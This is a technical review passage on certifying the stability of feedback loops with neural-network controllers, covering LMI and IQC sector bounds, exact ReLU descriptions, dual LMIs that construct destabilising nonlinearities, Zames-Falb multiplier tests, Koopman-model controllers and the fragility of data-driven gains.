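Yin and colleagues' first example is the pendulum with 64 tanh neurons described earlier. They assumed that the first layer's inputs stay within ±0.1 and the angle within ±0.73 radians, and both assumptions hold throughout the resulting ellipse. For inputs within ±0.1, the first layer's sectors lie between 0.997 and 1. The first layer is therefore almost linear in the certified region, and the proof covers little of the controller's nonlinear behavior.

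In the second example, the controller steers a car travelling at 28 metres per second along a lane. The state consists of the distance to the lane edge, the heading error and their rates of change. The controller again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle saturates at 30 degrees. The analysis also allows for an unknown stable linear system with gain up to 0.1 at the actuator. Yin and colleagues compared sector constraints alone with the same constraints plus the one-step O'Shea–Zames–Falb inequality, which they call the off-by-one IQC.

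| | Sectors only | Sectors and off-by-one |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P, first-layer range ±0.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹, same range | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Widest first-layer range that is feasible | ±0.67 | ±1.4 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states, so the certified region grew by a factor of about 1.85 rather than 3.4. The last row may be more important because it shows that the slope information lets the LMI handle clearly nonlinear neurons. At ±1.4, the lower sector limit of tanh is only 0.63.

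Off-by-one constraints make P larger. Each one requires storing one past value as an extra state, so 64 neurons add 64 states to the car's four. The number of unknown entries in P rises from 10 to 2,346.

### Exact descriptions of ReLU

Sectors and slopes are still approximations of an activation function. For ReLU an exact description exists: y = max(0, v) if and only if

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0

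*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) builds these polynomial conditions into the search for a Lyapunov function V. A sum-of-squares program searches for polynomials that prove V decreases by writing the relevant expression as a sum of squares plus multiples of the constraints. For a fixed degree, this is again a semidefinite program. V may depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state, which makes it piecewise polynomial in the state. Tanh and the sigmoid have no exact description of this polynomial type and must be approximated first. *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023) also uses polynomial optimisation.

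The earlier identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) shows what exactness adds. Separate slope constraints could prove only a Lipschitz bound of 2 for it. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two ReLU outputs. The exact conditions give y₁² = xy₁ and y₂² = −xy₂, and multiplying inequalities gives y₁y₂ ≥ 0 and (y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) ≥ 0. Expanding the square and substituting then yields

(y₁ − y₂ − x)² ≤ −y₁y₂ ≤ 0

so y₁ − y₂ must equal x. A program can find this proof if the user includes the products of constraints.

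Korda tested the method, with a quadratic V, on random linear plants with random ReLU networks. For a plant with 10 states, a network with one layer of 500 neurons took 59 seconds on a laptop, and one with 30 layers of 20 neurons took 16 seconds. For a plant with 50 states, a network of 10 neurons took 46 seconds, but with 100 neurons, setting up the problem alone took more than two hours. The program certified every stable loop in the sample, though random networks may be easier to certify than trained ones.

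### When the plant is uncertain too

Yin and colleagues' LMI contains products such as AᵀPA, so a certificate for one plant gives little information about similar plants. Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, rewrite the LMI so that the plant matrices A and B enter linearly. If each entry of A and B is known only to lie in an interval, they can then check only the plants whose entries are all at interval endpoints, since every other plant is a weighted average of these. But with n states and m inputs, there can be 2^(n(n+m)) such plants.

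Zhang and Xu therefore derive three conditions that take less computation and bound the effect of the uncertain entries without listing combinations. They prove that if one of these conditions has a solution, the others do too, which makes the one with the fewest unknowns the natural choice.

They tested it on chains of carts with springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping each known to within 5 per cent. For three carts, the extreme-combination test took 673 seconds and certified a volume of 2,051, while the fastest condition took 0.17 seconds and certified 2,036, a drop of 0.7 per cent. For four carts, the extreme-combination test did not finish in three hours, while the fastest condition took 0.32 seconds. On Yin and colleagues' pendulum controller, with a pendulum length between 0.49 and 0.51 metres, the certified volumes were 1.560 and 1.561.

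These comparisons measure only the loss from using the condition that takes less computation, because both tests use the same sectors and ellipsoid. Interval descriptions cause a separate loss. A single unknown length changes several entries of the pendulum's matrices together, but the certificate lets them vary independently and so also covers pendulums that cannot exist.

### Staying close to a reference model

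Zenati and Aouf use the same tools to bound how far a loop with a neural controller can deviate from a trusted linear loop, rather than to find a region of attraction. They write the deviation as a dynamical system, describe the remaining nonlinearities by IQCs and compute a gain.

Their first case is a robot arm whose controller has 13 hidden neurons. They report that the L2 norm of the angle error is at most 0.04009 times the combined L2 norm of the reference signal and the reference model's angle. From this they draw a band around the reference trajectory and state that the arm's angle must stay inside it at every moment. This does not follow, because a bound on the L2 norm limits an error's energy, not its peak. For example, an error of 1 radian that lasts 0.0001 seconds has an L2 norm of 0.01. Their framework includes a separate bound on the peak error, which would be the right one for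 such a band.

The printed network data are also hard to reconcile with the value of 0.04009. They imply that the network's torque rises by 11.21 per radian at zero, while the arm's restoring term in the model is 10 per radian. The linearised loop would then be unstable, so no finite bound could hold near that point. The derivatives may refer to rescaled signals, but the value needs checking before anyone relies on it.

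### What restricts these certificates

The user has to choose the range v̄. Widening it lets the ellipsoid cover a larger region but loosens the sectors, which may leave the LMI without a solution. Yin and colleagues suggest setting the same range for every first-layer neuron, solving the LMI for a grid of values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. This requires solving the whole problem many times and imposes one range on neurons that may need very different ones. The result is still an ellipsoid, whatever the shape of the true region.

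A larger certificate can be more accurate, through more delays in the multipliers or a higher polynomial degree. One might hope for a formula that says how large is large enough. Korda shows that none exists for global stability. The argument starts from saturated linear systems, q(k+1) = sat(Dq(k)), where sat cuts every entry off at −1 and 1. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved in 2001 that no algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix D, whether such a system is globally asymptotically stable. But

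sat(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1

so a ReLU network with one hidden layer, connected to a trivial linear plant, reproduces any of these systems. Stability of linear plants with ReLU controllers is therefore undecidable too. If someone could compute, from the plant and the weights, a size at which every stable loop has a certificate, then trying all certificates up to that size would decide stability, which is impossible.

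The theorem concerns a method that must work for every network, so a particular network may still have a small certificate. The theorem also does not cover the local question that engineers mostly ask. Korda proves that if a loop has a sufficiently smooth Lyapunov function with quadratic bounds, a property closely related to exponential stability, then it has a polynomial Lyapunov function on any bounded region. The proof gives no usable limit on the polynomial's degree, so a failed search may mean only that the degree was too low. The failed LMI may still provide further information.

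## Finding a destabilising function when a certificate fails

Two loops with a single state show what a failed certificate can mean. In both, φ is an unknown function with φ(0) = 0 and slopes between 0 and 1. The first loop is

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.6φ(x(k))

The linear part has a gain of 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2 and φ may have a gain of 1, so the small-gain test fails because the product of the gains exceeds 1. The failure is justified here because some permitted functions keep the state from decaying to zero. If φ(1) = 5/6, a state of 1 stays at 1 forever, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1. Many permitted functions take this value at 1, including φ(x) = 5x/6.

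Changing 0.6 to −0.6 leaves the gain at 1.2, so the test still fails. But φ(x) is x times a ratio between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies the state by a factor between −0.1 and 0.5, and the loop is stable for every permitted φ. The small-gain test fails because it also covers φ(x) = −5x/6, which has a gain below 1 and would hold every state in place. The slope limits exclude that function, so the test is too conservative for the class the engineer cares about.

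### The dual LMI

For certificates in the form of an LMI, a second LMI can help to tell the two cases apart. Write w = φ(x). The slope limits imply w(x − w) ≥ 0, so the certificate looks for numbers P > 0 and M ≥ 0 such that

P(x₊² − x²) + 2Mw(x − w) < 0 for all x and w that are not both zero

where x₊ is the next state. With −0.6 in the loop, P = 1 and M = 0.3 turn the left side into −0.75x² − 0.24w², so this LMI certifies the loop that the small-gain test rejected. With +0.6, take x = 1 and w = 5/6. The next state is 1, the first term vanishes, and the second is never negative. This one pair of numbers rules out every P and M at once.

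Larger LMIs work similarly, but may need more than one trial vector. If no P and M satisfy the LMI, there is a finite collection of vectors h for which the left side, evaluated at each h and summed, is nonnegative for every permitted P and M. Summing the matrices hhᵀ gives a matrix H, and the conditions on H form another LMI, called the dual, which has a solution exactly when the original has none. But a dual solution does not prove instability, because its vectors may not occur in any possible motion of the loop.

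### From a rank-one solution to a function

Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, give a condition under which H does prove instability. Their loop has several activations that all use the same function φ, like a network whose neurons are all tanh:

q(k+1) = Aq(k) + Bw(k), z(k) = Cq(k) + Dw(k), wᵢ = φ(zᵢ)

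They assume that A is stable, that D has norm below 1, and that the slopes of φ lie between 0 and 1. Their certificate uses static O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers, which compare the neurons with one another at the same instant.

Suppose H has rank one. It then comes from a single vector, with a state part h₁ and an output part h₂. The first equation of the dual LMI becomes

h₁h₁ᵀ = (Ah₁ + Bh₂)(Ah₁ + Bh₂)ᵀ

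so Ah₁ + Bh₂ equals either h₁ or −h₁. The theorem's sign condition requires that no entry of Ah₁ + Bh₂ have the opposite sign to the same entry of h₁. This leaves h₁, which means that the state h₁ does not move as long as the neurons' outputs are h₂.

There must also be a permitted φ that produces these outputs. The neurons' inputs are z* = Ch₁ + Dh₂, and their outputs are w* = h₂. The second equation of the dual LMI is

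w*(z* − w*)ᵀ = 1fᵀ + g1ᵀ + X

where 1 is a column of ones, f and g have no negative entries, and X has a zero diagonal and no positive entries. For two neurons i and j, multiply both sides by eᵢ − eⱼ, transposed on the left and as it stands on the right, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The terms with f and g cancel, leaving

(wᵢ* − wⱼ*)((zᵢ* − zⱼ*) − (wᵢ* − wⱼ*)) = −Xᵢⱼ − Xⱼᵢ ≥ 0

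The line through any two distinct points (zᵢ*, wᵢ*) therefore has a slope between 0 and 1. The diagonal entries give the same result for the line from each point to the origin.

The function φ joins the points and the origin with straight lines, in order of z, and is constant beyond the outermost points. A loop with this φ that starts at h₁ stays there, so no certificate can prove global stability for the whole class. In the scalar loop with +0.6, φ is zero for negative x, 5x/6 between 0 and 1, and 5/6 above 1.

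### The numerical examples

The first example in the 2025 paper has two states and four activations. The dual solution has rank one and gives h₁ = (1.390, 1.034), with these points for φ:

| Neuron | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.928 | −0.0513 |
| 2 | −1.242 | −0.0582 |
| 3 | −0.444 | −0.0513 |
| 4 | 0.921 | 0.0151 |

Substituting these values into the equations confirms the equilibrium. The function's slope never exceeds 0.12, although the class allows slopes up to 1. A simulated run from (−0.5, −0.5) converges to zero, so a few runs from that side would not have revealed the instability. With the printed matrices, however, small displacements in the direction of h₁ grow by about 7 per cent per step.

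The second example concerns odd functions, φ(−z) = −φ(z), such as tanh. Restricting to odd functions allows more multipliers, which makes the certificate less conservative, but a destabilising function must also pass through the reflection of every point through the origin. The dual solution again has rank one, and it gives an equilibrium at (1.724, −0.169) and a function with slopes up to 0.31.

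In both examples, the printed D has a norm above 1, which violates the theorem's assumption. That assumption is mainly there to make the loop well posed. The counterexamples remain valid because the functions found are flat enough to keep the norm of D times the steepest slope below 1, which is enough for the loop to have exactly one solution at each step.

Gyotoku and colleagues leave open what the sign condition means for the system. For odd functions, the excluded case Ah₁ + Bh₂ = −h₁ also disproves global stability. The state moves from h₁ to −h₁, which changes the sign of every output, so the next step returns the state to h₁. For example, x(k+1) = −0.5x(k) − 0.6φ(x(k)) with φ(x) = 5x/6 can alternate between 1 and −1.

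### Continuous time, and solutions of higher rank

The sign condition is unnecessary in continuous time. There, as Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2024) show in *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems*, the first equation for a rank-one H is

(Ah₁ + Bh₂)h₁ᵀ + h₁(Ah₁ + Bh₂)ᵀ = 0

Since h₁ is not zero, this forces Ah₁ + Bh₂ = 0, so h₁ is an equilibrium.

One of their examples yields an odd function that is zero for inputs up to 0.199, rises to 0.112 at 0.337 and is constant beyond that. With this function, the loop can also rest at (−1.288, 1.158). Linearisation at zero would not reveal this, because small displacements leave every neuron on the flat middle piece and die out. The norm of D is above 1 here too, and the function is too steep for the argument above to show that the loop is well posed.

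The rank condition fails for the oscillator with force 0.5φ(x), where the slopes of φ are between 0 and 1. For a single activation, the LMI is equivalent to the circle criterion, which fails here because 0.5 is above the limit of 0.36, so the dual has a solution. That solution cannot have rank one, because a rank-one solution would give an equilibrium away from zero, where φ(x) = 2x, and this is impossible when the slopes of φ are at most 1.

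One solution of rank two comes from the force 0.25x + 0.2x'. This force cancels the friction and a quarter of the stiffness, so the mass swings forever at frequency 0.866. The two vectors in H are the states and outputs at two moments a quarter of a cycle apart. The motion satisfies the inequality for φ on average over a cycle, which is all the dual LMI requires. But no function of x alone can produce this force, because the force at a given x depends on which way the mass is moving. A rank-two H does not prove the loop stable, but the Popov criterion does, so the LMI's failure was conservative.

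A solver can also return an H of higher rank even when a rank-one solution exists, because any sum of solutions is also a solution. Minimising the trace of H tends to lower its rank but is not guaranteed to.

### ReLU itself

Everything so far concerns a class of functions. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes φ as ReLU and describes it exactly by inequalities. In one of its examples, with two states and five neurons, the LMI for slope-restricted functions fails to certify stability but the LMI for ReLU succeeds.

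If the new LMI fails and its dual has a rank-one solution, the loop with its actual activations is unstable. The dual solution gives vectors h₁ and h₂ and a rate λ ≥ 0 with Ah₁ + Bh₂ = λh₁, and a state that starts at h₁ moves along a straight line as e^(λt)h₁. In one example λ is 0.104, so the state doubles about every 6.7 time units, and only one of the five neurons is active. Without biases, doubling the starting state of a ReLU loop doubles the whole trajectory, so local and global stability are the same.

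In another example, the dual solution does not have rank one. Nishinaka and colleagues then try a sequence of larger dual LMIs, whose matrices also contain the vectors λh, λ²h and so on. The second LMI in the sequence does not give a rank-one solution, but the third does, with λ = 0.486. They have no proof that some LMI in the sequence always will. The method also looks only for states that escape along a straight line, so it would miss a loop whose state spirals outwards.

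### Constructing periodic motions

A search for equilibria cannot succeed for the loop that served earlier as a counterexample to Kalman's conjecture,

y(k+1) = 1.8y(k) − 0.81y(k−1) − φ(y(k))

An equilibrium away from zero would need φ(y) = −0.01y, which no increasing function satisfies. The loop can still cycle, and *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (Seiler and Carrasco, 2020) shows how to build a φ that makes it do so.

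The construction starts by assuming that the output of φ is a sampled cosine that repeats every T steps. The linear part G turns this into another cosine with a different size and phase, which must be the input of φ. An increasing φ can connect the two sequences if larger inputs never go with smaller outputs. Because there are only T samples, this order survives a small phase error. In a loop with negative feedback, the phase of G at that frequency may differ from 180° by up to 180°/T. For slopes limited to K, the same condition applies to G + 1/K, which gives a formula for the smallest K that allows such a φ at each frequency. The search then consists of evaluating this formula at many frequencies.

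For odd functions, the best result is a cycle of period six at K = 1.3575. The function rises to 0.5 at y = 0.368, stays flat until y = 0.712, rises to 1 at y = 1.081 and is constant beyond. Both rising pieces have the maximum slope. The loop then repeats the values

−1.081, −0.368, 0.712, 1.081, 0.368, −0.712

which anyone can check by hand. If φ need not be odd, a cycle of period seven exists from K = 1.3028373. A computer search over O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers certifies every K up to 1.3028317. The two results together fix the limit to five decimal places, and the test with a single delay, which gave 1.30, was already very close to it.

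Seiler and Carrasco's construction treats one scalar function and finds oscillations. The dual LMI handles many copies of a function, but its basic form finds only equilibria.

### Does failure of the multiplier test imply instability?

This close agreement gives some reason to hope that a destabilising function exists whenever no O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier exists, as Carrasco and co-workers conjectured for discrete-time loops. The question was still open in 2021, though *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) describes the test as fairly close to exact.

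In *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, Kharitenko and Scherer (2022) proved that the test is exact for a larger problem, in which several identical copies of G share one slope-restricted function of several variables. If the test fails, their proof constructs a destabilising function for some number of copies. The test result does not depend on the number of copies, so the test could be conservative for a single copy.

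Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, showed that it can be. His loop is

y(k+2) = −1.8y(k+1) − 0.9y(k) + 1.1φ(y(k+1)) + 0.6φ(y(k))

No multiplier exists for slopes above about 1.8408, but a new test certifies the loop up to 2.1466, and an instability criterion applies from 2.1471. The test can use any quadratic inequality that holds for N successive inputs and outputs of an increasing function. Checking an inequality exactly requires solving a hard problem for every possible ordering of the N inputs and zero, which is 720 orderings for N = 5. Kharitenko replaces the hard problem with a stricter condition that can be written as an LMI. With N = 5, this condition gives the 2.1466 bound, while multipliers over the same five steps certify slopes only up to 1.7336.

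The upper figure is numerical, but an exact certificate in rational numbers at slope 2 rules out rounding error. Kharitenko credits ChatGPT 5.5 with a two-step example showing that such inequalities go beyond the multipliers.

### The destabilising function and the trained network

When the analyst cuts the loop at every activation, the counterexample has the trained weights but a different activation function. In the first example with four neurons, the function found has slopes of at most 0.12, whereas tanh has slope 1 at zero. This function disproves stability for the class, but the loop may still be stable with tanh. The dual-LMI examples are small, with two states and four or five activations, and none contains a trained network.

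The scalar loop with +0.6 shows how to use a counterexample. Suppose the trained component is φ(x) = 0.8 tanh x. Its slopes lie between 0 and 0.8, so it is in the same class as the destabilising line 5x/6. But the loop with this component is stable, because each step multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 0.98. The destabilising line outputs 5/6 at x = 1, while the component's output never exceeds 0.8. Narrowing the class to slopes between 0 and 0.8 excludes the line and lowers the product of the gains to 0.96, so the loop now passes even the small-gain test.

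If the component is tanh x itself, the same comparison gives a warning. Near zero, each step multiplies the state by about 1.1, so the equilibrium at zero is unstable and the loop settles at 0.79 or −0.79.

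## Certified and observed stability of learned controllers and models

Measuring how loose a certificate is requires comparing the certified limit with the perturbation size at which the loop becomes unstable. That size is rarely available for a trained network. Many studies instead simulate the certified loop, which shows how it behaved in those runs but not how much more perturbation it would have tolerated.

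### Gain limits during training

Jin and Lavaei, in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2018), limited each partial derivative of a learned controller's output and used a semidefinite program to check that every controller within these limits would stabilise the plant. Separate limits are more informative than one Lipschitz constant because they can differ between inputs. In simulations of flight formation and power-grid frequency control, the trained controllers still performed well within the limits.

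*Stability-certified reinforcement learning via spectral normalization* (Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways to use a gain limit. The first keeps the network's gain low enough for the small-gain condition to hold, which can restrict the controller so much that it performs poorly. The second trains with spectral normalisation and then runs an LMI test, which can succeed near the equilibrium even when the small-gain condition fails. This method performed better in simulation, but its guarantee is only local.

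*Neural Lander* (2019), by Guanya Shi and colleagues, used a neural network on a real drone to predict the force that the drone's own airflow exerts on it close to the ground. The thrust command depends on the predicted force, which in turn depends on the thrust, so the controller has to solve this loop at every step. Shi and colleagues limited the network's Lipschitz constant so that repeated substitution converges to a single command, as in the incremental small-gain theorem. The drone landed and followed trajectories more accurately than with a baseline controller. The better tracking is good evidence for the learned force model, but it does not show how far the Lipschitz limit was from the point of instability.

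### Controllers that approximate a trusted one

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several moves ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first move, then replans. The optimisation can be too slow for a fast machine, so engineers train neural networks to imitate the controller. If the original controller stabilises the plant, the imitation error can be treated as the perturbation Δ.

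Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, derive stability conditions from the worst-case imitation error and a Lipschitz constant. For ReLU networks, they compute both exactly by mixed-integer optimisation, which avoids the conservatism of using estimated bounds.

The oscillator shows why one needs both. Suppose a network imitates the controller −3x with an error of at most 0.01. This bound alone proves that the mass eventually stays within about 0.032 of zero, but not that it settles at zero, since the error could be a constant push. If the error also vanishes at zero and has a Lipschitz constant below 0.3995 on that interval, the small-gain condition holds there and the mass settles at zero.

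Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also compare a network with a stable baseline controller. They compute inner and outer approximations of the region in which the network is stable. The true region lies between the two, so the inner approximation leaves out at most the gap between them.

*Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) analyses a controller that approximates MPC by random sampling. It has no trained components, but the stability argument has the same form. At each step, the controller simulates M random control sequences on a model of the plant, gives more weight to those with lower objective values, and applies the weighted average of their first inputs. With high probability, this input differs from the exact MPC input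 by at most b|x| + e, where |x| is the distance from equilibrium.

Suppose that exact MPC shrinks a suitably weighted distance to equilibrium by a factor β at every step. The part of the error proportional to |x| raises this factor to at most β + cLb, where L bounds the effect of the control on the next state and c accounts for the weighting. Yoon and Kim's small-gain condition is

cLb ≤ (1 − β)/2

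The constant part e does not affect the factor, but it keeps the state from settling exactly at zero.

Yoon and Kim's test case is a damped pendulum hanging downwards, with a new control input every 0.1 seconds. The certified β is 0.936, c is √19.5 and L is 0.10, so the condition holds for b up to about 0.072. They estimate b at roughly zero, which satisfies the condition. In simulation, exact MPC multiplied the distance by 0.854 per step, which is faster convergence than the certified rate. Replacing β with 0.854 in the condition would more than double the largest permitted b.

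The bound on the remaining error is much looser. With noise acting on the pendulum, the average distance from equilibrium settled at 0.2 to 0.4 in simulation, while the certified bound is of order 100. A rough calculation from the published constants suggests that most of this bound comes from assuming the worst-case control and state whenever sampling fails, which the proof allows in 5 per cent of steps. The approximation error and the noise contribute only about 10 to 15, excluding a sampling term whose constant Yoon and Kim do not give.

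A much simpler argument gives a tighter bound on the distance |x|. The theorem covers only runs that stay in a region where the MPC cost is at most about 335. The cost is at least 20|x|², so |x| never exceeds about 4.1 in these runs. Yoon and Kim chose this region so that 90 per cent of the simulated runs would stay inside it, and the theory does not predict that percentage.

Yoon and Kim did not increase the approximation error until the loop failed, so none of these numbers is a stability limit. The pendulum would also settle without control, since its linearised eigenvalues have magnitude 0.84. Yoon and Kim report that settings with weak damping or a badly conditioned distance measure gave no certificate, and that they selected the published setting for its large margin.

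### A learned model that predicts decay when the plant diverges

A Koopman model describes a nonlinear plant by linear equations in a larger set of variables. An encoder, usually a neural network, computes the extra variables from the measured state. Engineers can then design a linear controller and check the eigenvalues of the model with that controller in place. Abuduweili and Liu call this check the nominal certificate and show that it can be wrong even when the model predicts the next physical state perfectly.

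Their example is the plant

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + 0.2x(k)² + u(k)

with one extra variable, s = x². The model is

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + 0.2s(k) + u(k)
s(k+1) = −0.1x(k) + 0.9s(k) − 0.75u(k)

The first equation is exact whenever s = x², but the second is a poor approximation of x(k+1)². A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs, gives u = −0.022x + 0.863s for this model. The closed-loop eigenvalues are then 0.95 and 0.38, so the model predicts that the state decays.

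On the plant, the controller recomputes s from the measured x at every step, which gives

x(k+1) = 1.078x(k) + 1.063x(k)²

Small states therefore grow by about 7.8 per cent per step. From an initial state of 0.01, the model predicts 0.0027 after 30 steps, but the plant reaches 1.29.

The controller fails because it relies on s to brake the motion. In the model, s approaches −0.12x as the state decays, which lowers the multiplier of x from 1.078 to 0.951. But the real s is a square, so it can't be negative, and near zero it is so much smaller than x that it provides almost no braking.

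### The complex-radius margin

The gap between the model and the plant can be treated as a perturbation. Let M be the matrix of the model with its controller, and F the Jacobian of the real loop at the target. Let J be the Jacobian of the encoding, including the physical state, and let C select the physical state from the larger set of variables, so that CJ = I. Define the error as E = JF − MJ. Then

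(M + EC)J = MJ + E = JF

so every eigenvalue of F is also an eigenvalue of M + EC. C has norm 1, so the perturbation EC is no larger than E. If E is smaller than the complex stability radius of M, the plant is locally stable. This is Abuduweili and Liu's first margin. EC is a real matrix, so the same argument would work with the real radius, which is never smaller.

In the scalar example, the error is 0.083 and the radius is 0.023, so the margin test correctly does not certify the controller. The test is not very loose here, because the error is in one entry of M and changing that entry by 0.029 is enough to move an eigenvalue to 1.

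Abduweili and Liu's tangent-invariant Koopman (TIK) method removes most of the error by fitting a linear model to recorded transitions near the target and forcing the Koopman matrices to agree with it. In the example, TIK sets the two wrong coefficients in the second equation to zero. The new controller gives the plant a multiplier of 0.397.

### Forty controllers that passed the nominal test

Abduweili and Liu repeated the comparison with neural encoders on four simulated plants that are unstable without control. Two are versions of an upright pole on a moving cart, the third has two linked poles on the cart, and the fourth is an upright double pendulum. They trained ten models per plant. All 40 standard Koopman controllers stabilised their own models but were locally unstable on the plant.

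| Controller | Pole on cart (two versions) | Two poles on cart | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With a penalty on encoder prediction errors | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Models stable by construction (two methods) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Neural model, linearised at every step | 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TIK | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

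The table counts controllers that were locally stable on the simulated plant. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to stability. On one of the single-pole plants, the standard model had a prediction error of 0.013 over 14 steps and the model with the penalty had an error of 0.012, yet all the controllers from the standard model failed and all those from the model with the penalty worked.

The models in the third row are constrained to be stable without control. Abduweili and Liu prove that such a model cannot match the slopes of an unstable plant at its equilibrium, because it would then share the plant's unstable eigenvalue. The constraint is sensible for a plant that is stable on its own but harmful for an upright pole.

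The error norms help explain the failures of the standard controllers. On the same single-pole plant, the median error was 134. The model's largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.987, which is 0.013 from the unit circle, and the complex radius cannot exceed that distance. The error was therefore about 10,000 times too large for the margin test.

A strong penalty reduced the median error to 0.09, and all ten controllers were stable. But the radius was still at most about 0.016, so a typical controller would have failed the margin test by a factor of more than five. Abuduweili and Liu computed this error from the simulator's own derivatives, so a poor estimate of its size does not explain why stable controllers would fail. The test is conservative because its perturbation class includes every matrix of the same norm, whereas the actual error points in a direction that does little to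 destabilize the loop.

These experiments compare yes-or-no verdicts with the correct ones but do not measure how much error each loop would have tolerated. They also took place only in simulation, and noise and contact with objects on the real robots could change the result.

TIK succeeds at the target because its feedback there equals the LQR controller for the fitted linear model, so the neural part adds nothing to local stability. In a harder test with two poles on the cart and limits on state and input, TIK succeeded in 83 per cent of runs even after extra training, while the plain fitted LQR controller succeeded in 90 per cent.

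### Testing stability from recorded data

The first margin requires the plant's true Jacobian, which is unknown for a physical robot. Abuduweili and Liu's second test starts from the fitted linear model. It bounds the error in the fitted closed-loop Jacobian and compares this bound with the fitted Jacobian's real stability radius. If the bound is smaller, the plant and the fitted model are either both stable or both unstable, so the test can prove instability as well as stability.

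For a plant with one state, the radius is the distance from the multiplier to 1 or −1, whichever is closer. In the earlier example, the standard controller's multiplier of 1.078 has a radius of 0.078, so data that determine the slope to within less than 0.078 prove that the loop is unstable. With the TIK controller, the data need only determine the slope to within 0.603 to prove stability.

The error bound has one part for the plant's curvature and one for measurement noise. Curvature distorts the fitted slopes because the recorded transitions do not lie exactly at the target, and noise distorts them further. Abuduweili and Liu bound the effect of each transition and add up the bounds. The total is valid for every possible combination of errors, but it does not account for the tendency of random errors to cancel.

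Suppose an engineer estimates one slope from M transitions that start at h or −h, with noise of at most ε in each measurement. The summed bound on the slope error is ε/h for any M. If the noise values are independent and equally likely to be ε or −ε, the typical error is smaller than this bound by a factor of √M, which is about 220 for 50,000 transitions. The looseness comes from estimating the size of the perturbation, so a better perturbation class would not remove it. Abuduweili and Liu also give a bound that holds with a stated probability and accounts for noise values cancelling each other, but its noise assumptions can fail when the engineer designs the controller from the same noisy data.

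The test certified all 20 TIK controllers in each of six combinations of plant and data, and it never certified a standard controller. In the seventh (two poles on a cart, with measurement noise of 10⁻⁶), it certified none of the TIK controllers, although all 20 were stable.

Another experiment used standard controllers whose equilibrium also had to be found from data. The test was correct for 43 of 105 models, wrong for none, and inconclusive for the other 62 (59 per cent).

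The passes rely on an estimate of the plant's curvature, so they are not formal proofs. For data close to the target on the single-pole plant, the estimate was high enough in only 80 of 100 fits. The resulting bound still covered the true Jacobian error in all 100, evidently because the other steps were conservative enough to compensate, but this is not guaranteed in general.

### A certified limit beside the exact one

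Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, give an example small enough for an exact comparison. They study controllers whose gains are slightly wrong when an engineer implements them, for instance because of rounding. The plant is a mass that moves without friction, with position p and velocity v:

p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + 0.5u(k)
v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)

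For u = k₁p + k₂v, the loop is stable exactly when k₁ < 0, k₂ > −2 and k₂ < 0.5k₁. These conditions define a triangle in the (k₁, k₂) plane. The largest safe error in a pair of gains is the distance from that pair to the nearest side of the triangle. For k₁ = k₂ = −1, this distance is 1/√5, or about 0.447.

Li and colleagues use an LMI to find one quadratic Lyapunov function that works for every error up to a given size, and it certifies a limit of 0.333. This equals the small-gain bound because the norm of the transfer function from the control error to the state is exactly 3. The factor of 1.34 between the two limits comes entirely from the perturbation class, since the estimate of the error's size does not affect it and a linear plant has no region to restrict. The certificate also covers errors with memory, and 0.333 is the exact limit for those errors.

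The gap between the certified and exact limits depends on the controller. Both limits are 0.667 at k₁ = −0.667 and k₂ = −1.333, the gains that maximise the certified limit. The exact limit is largest, at 0.764, when the gains are about (−0.764, −1.236), the centre of the largest circle that fits in the triangle. Choosing gains to maximise the certified limit therefore gives a tolerance about 13 per cent below the best possible in this case.

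If an engineer knows the plant only through recorded data, the certified tolerance to changes in the controller can be zero. Suppose a plant x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) was recorded only under the controller u = −0.5x, and the state shrank to 0.3 of its value at every step. The data then show only that a − 0.5b = 0.3. This controller stabilises every plant that fits the data. But if its gain changes by any nonzero amount d, the multiplier becomes 0.3 + db, which is larger than 1 for some b that fits the data.

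Li and colleagues call this extreme fragility and prove that it occurs exactly when the recorded inputs and states do not vary independently enough. The real plant has only one value of b and may tolerate a sizeable change, but there is no longer a guarantee that it will. Varying the input while recording restores the guarantee.

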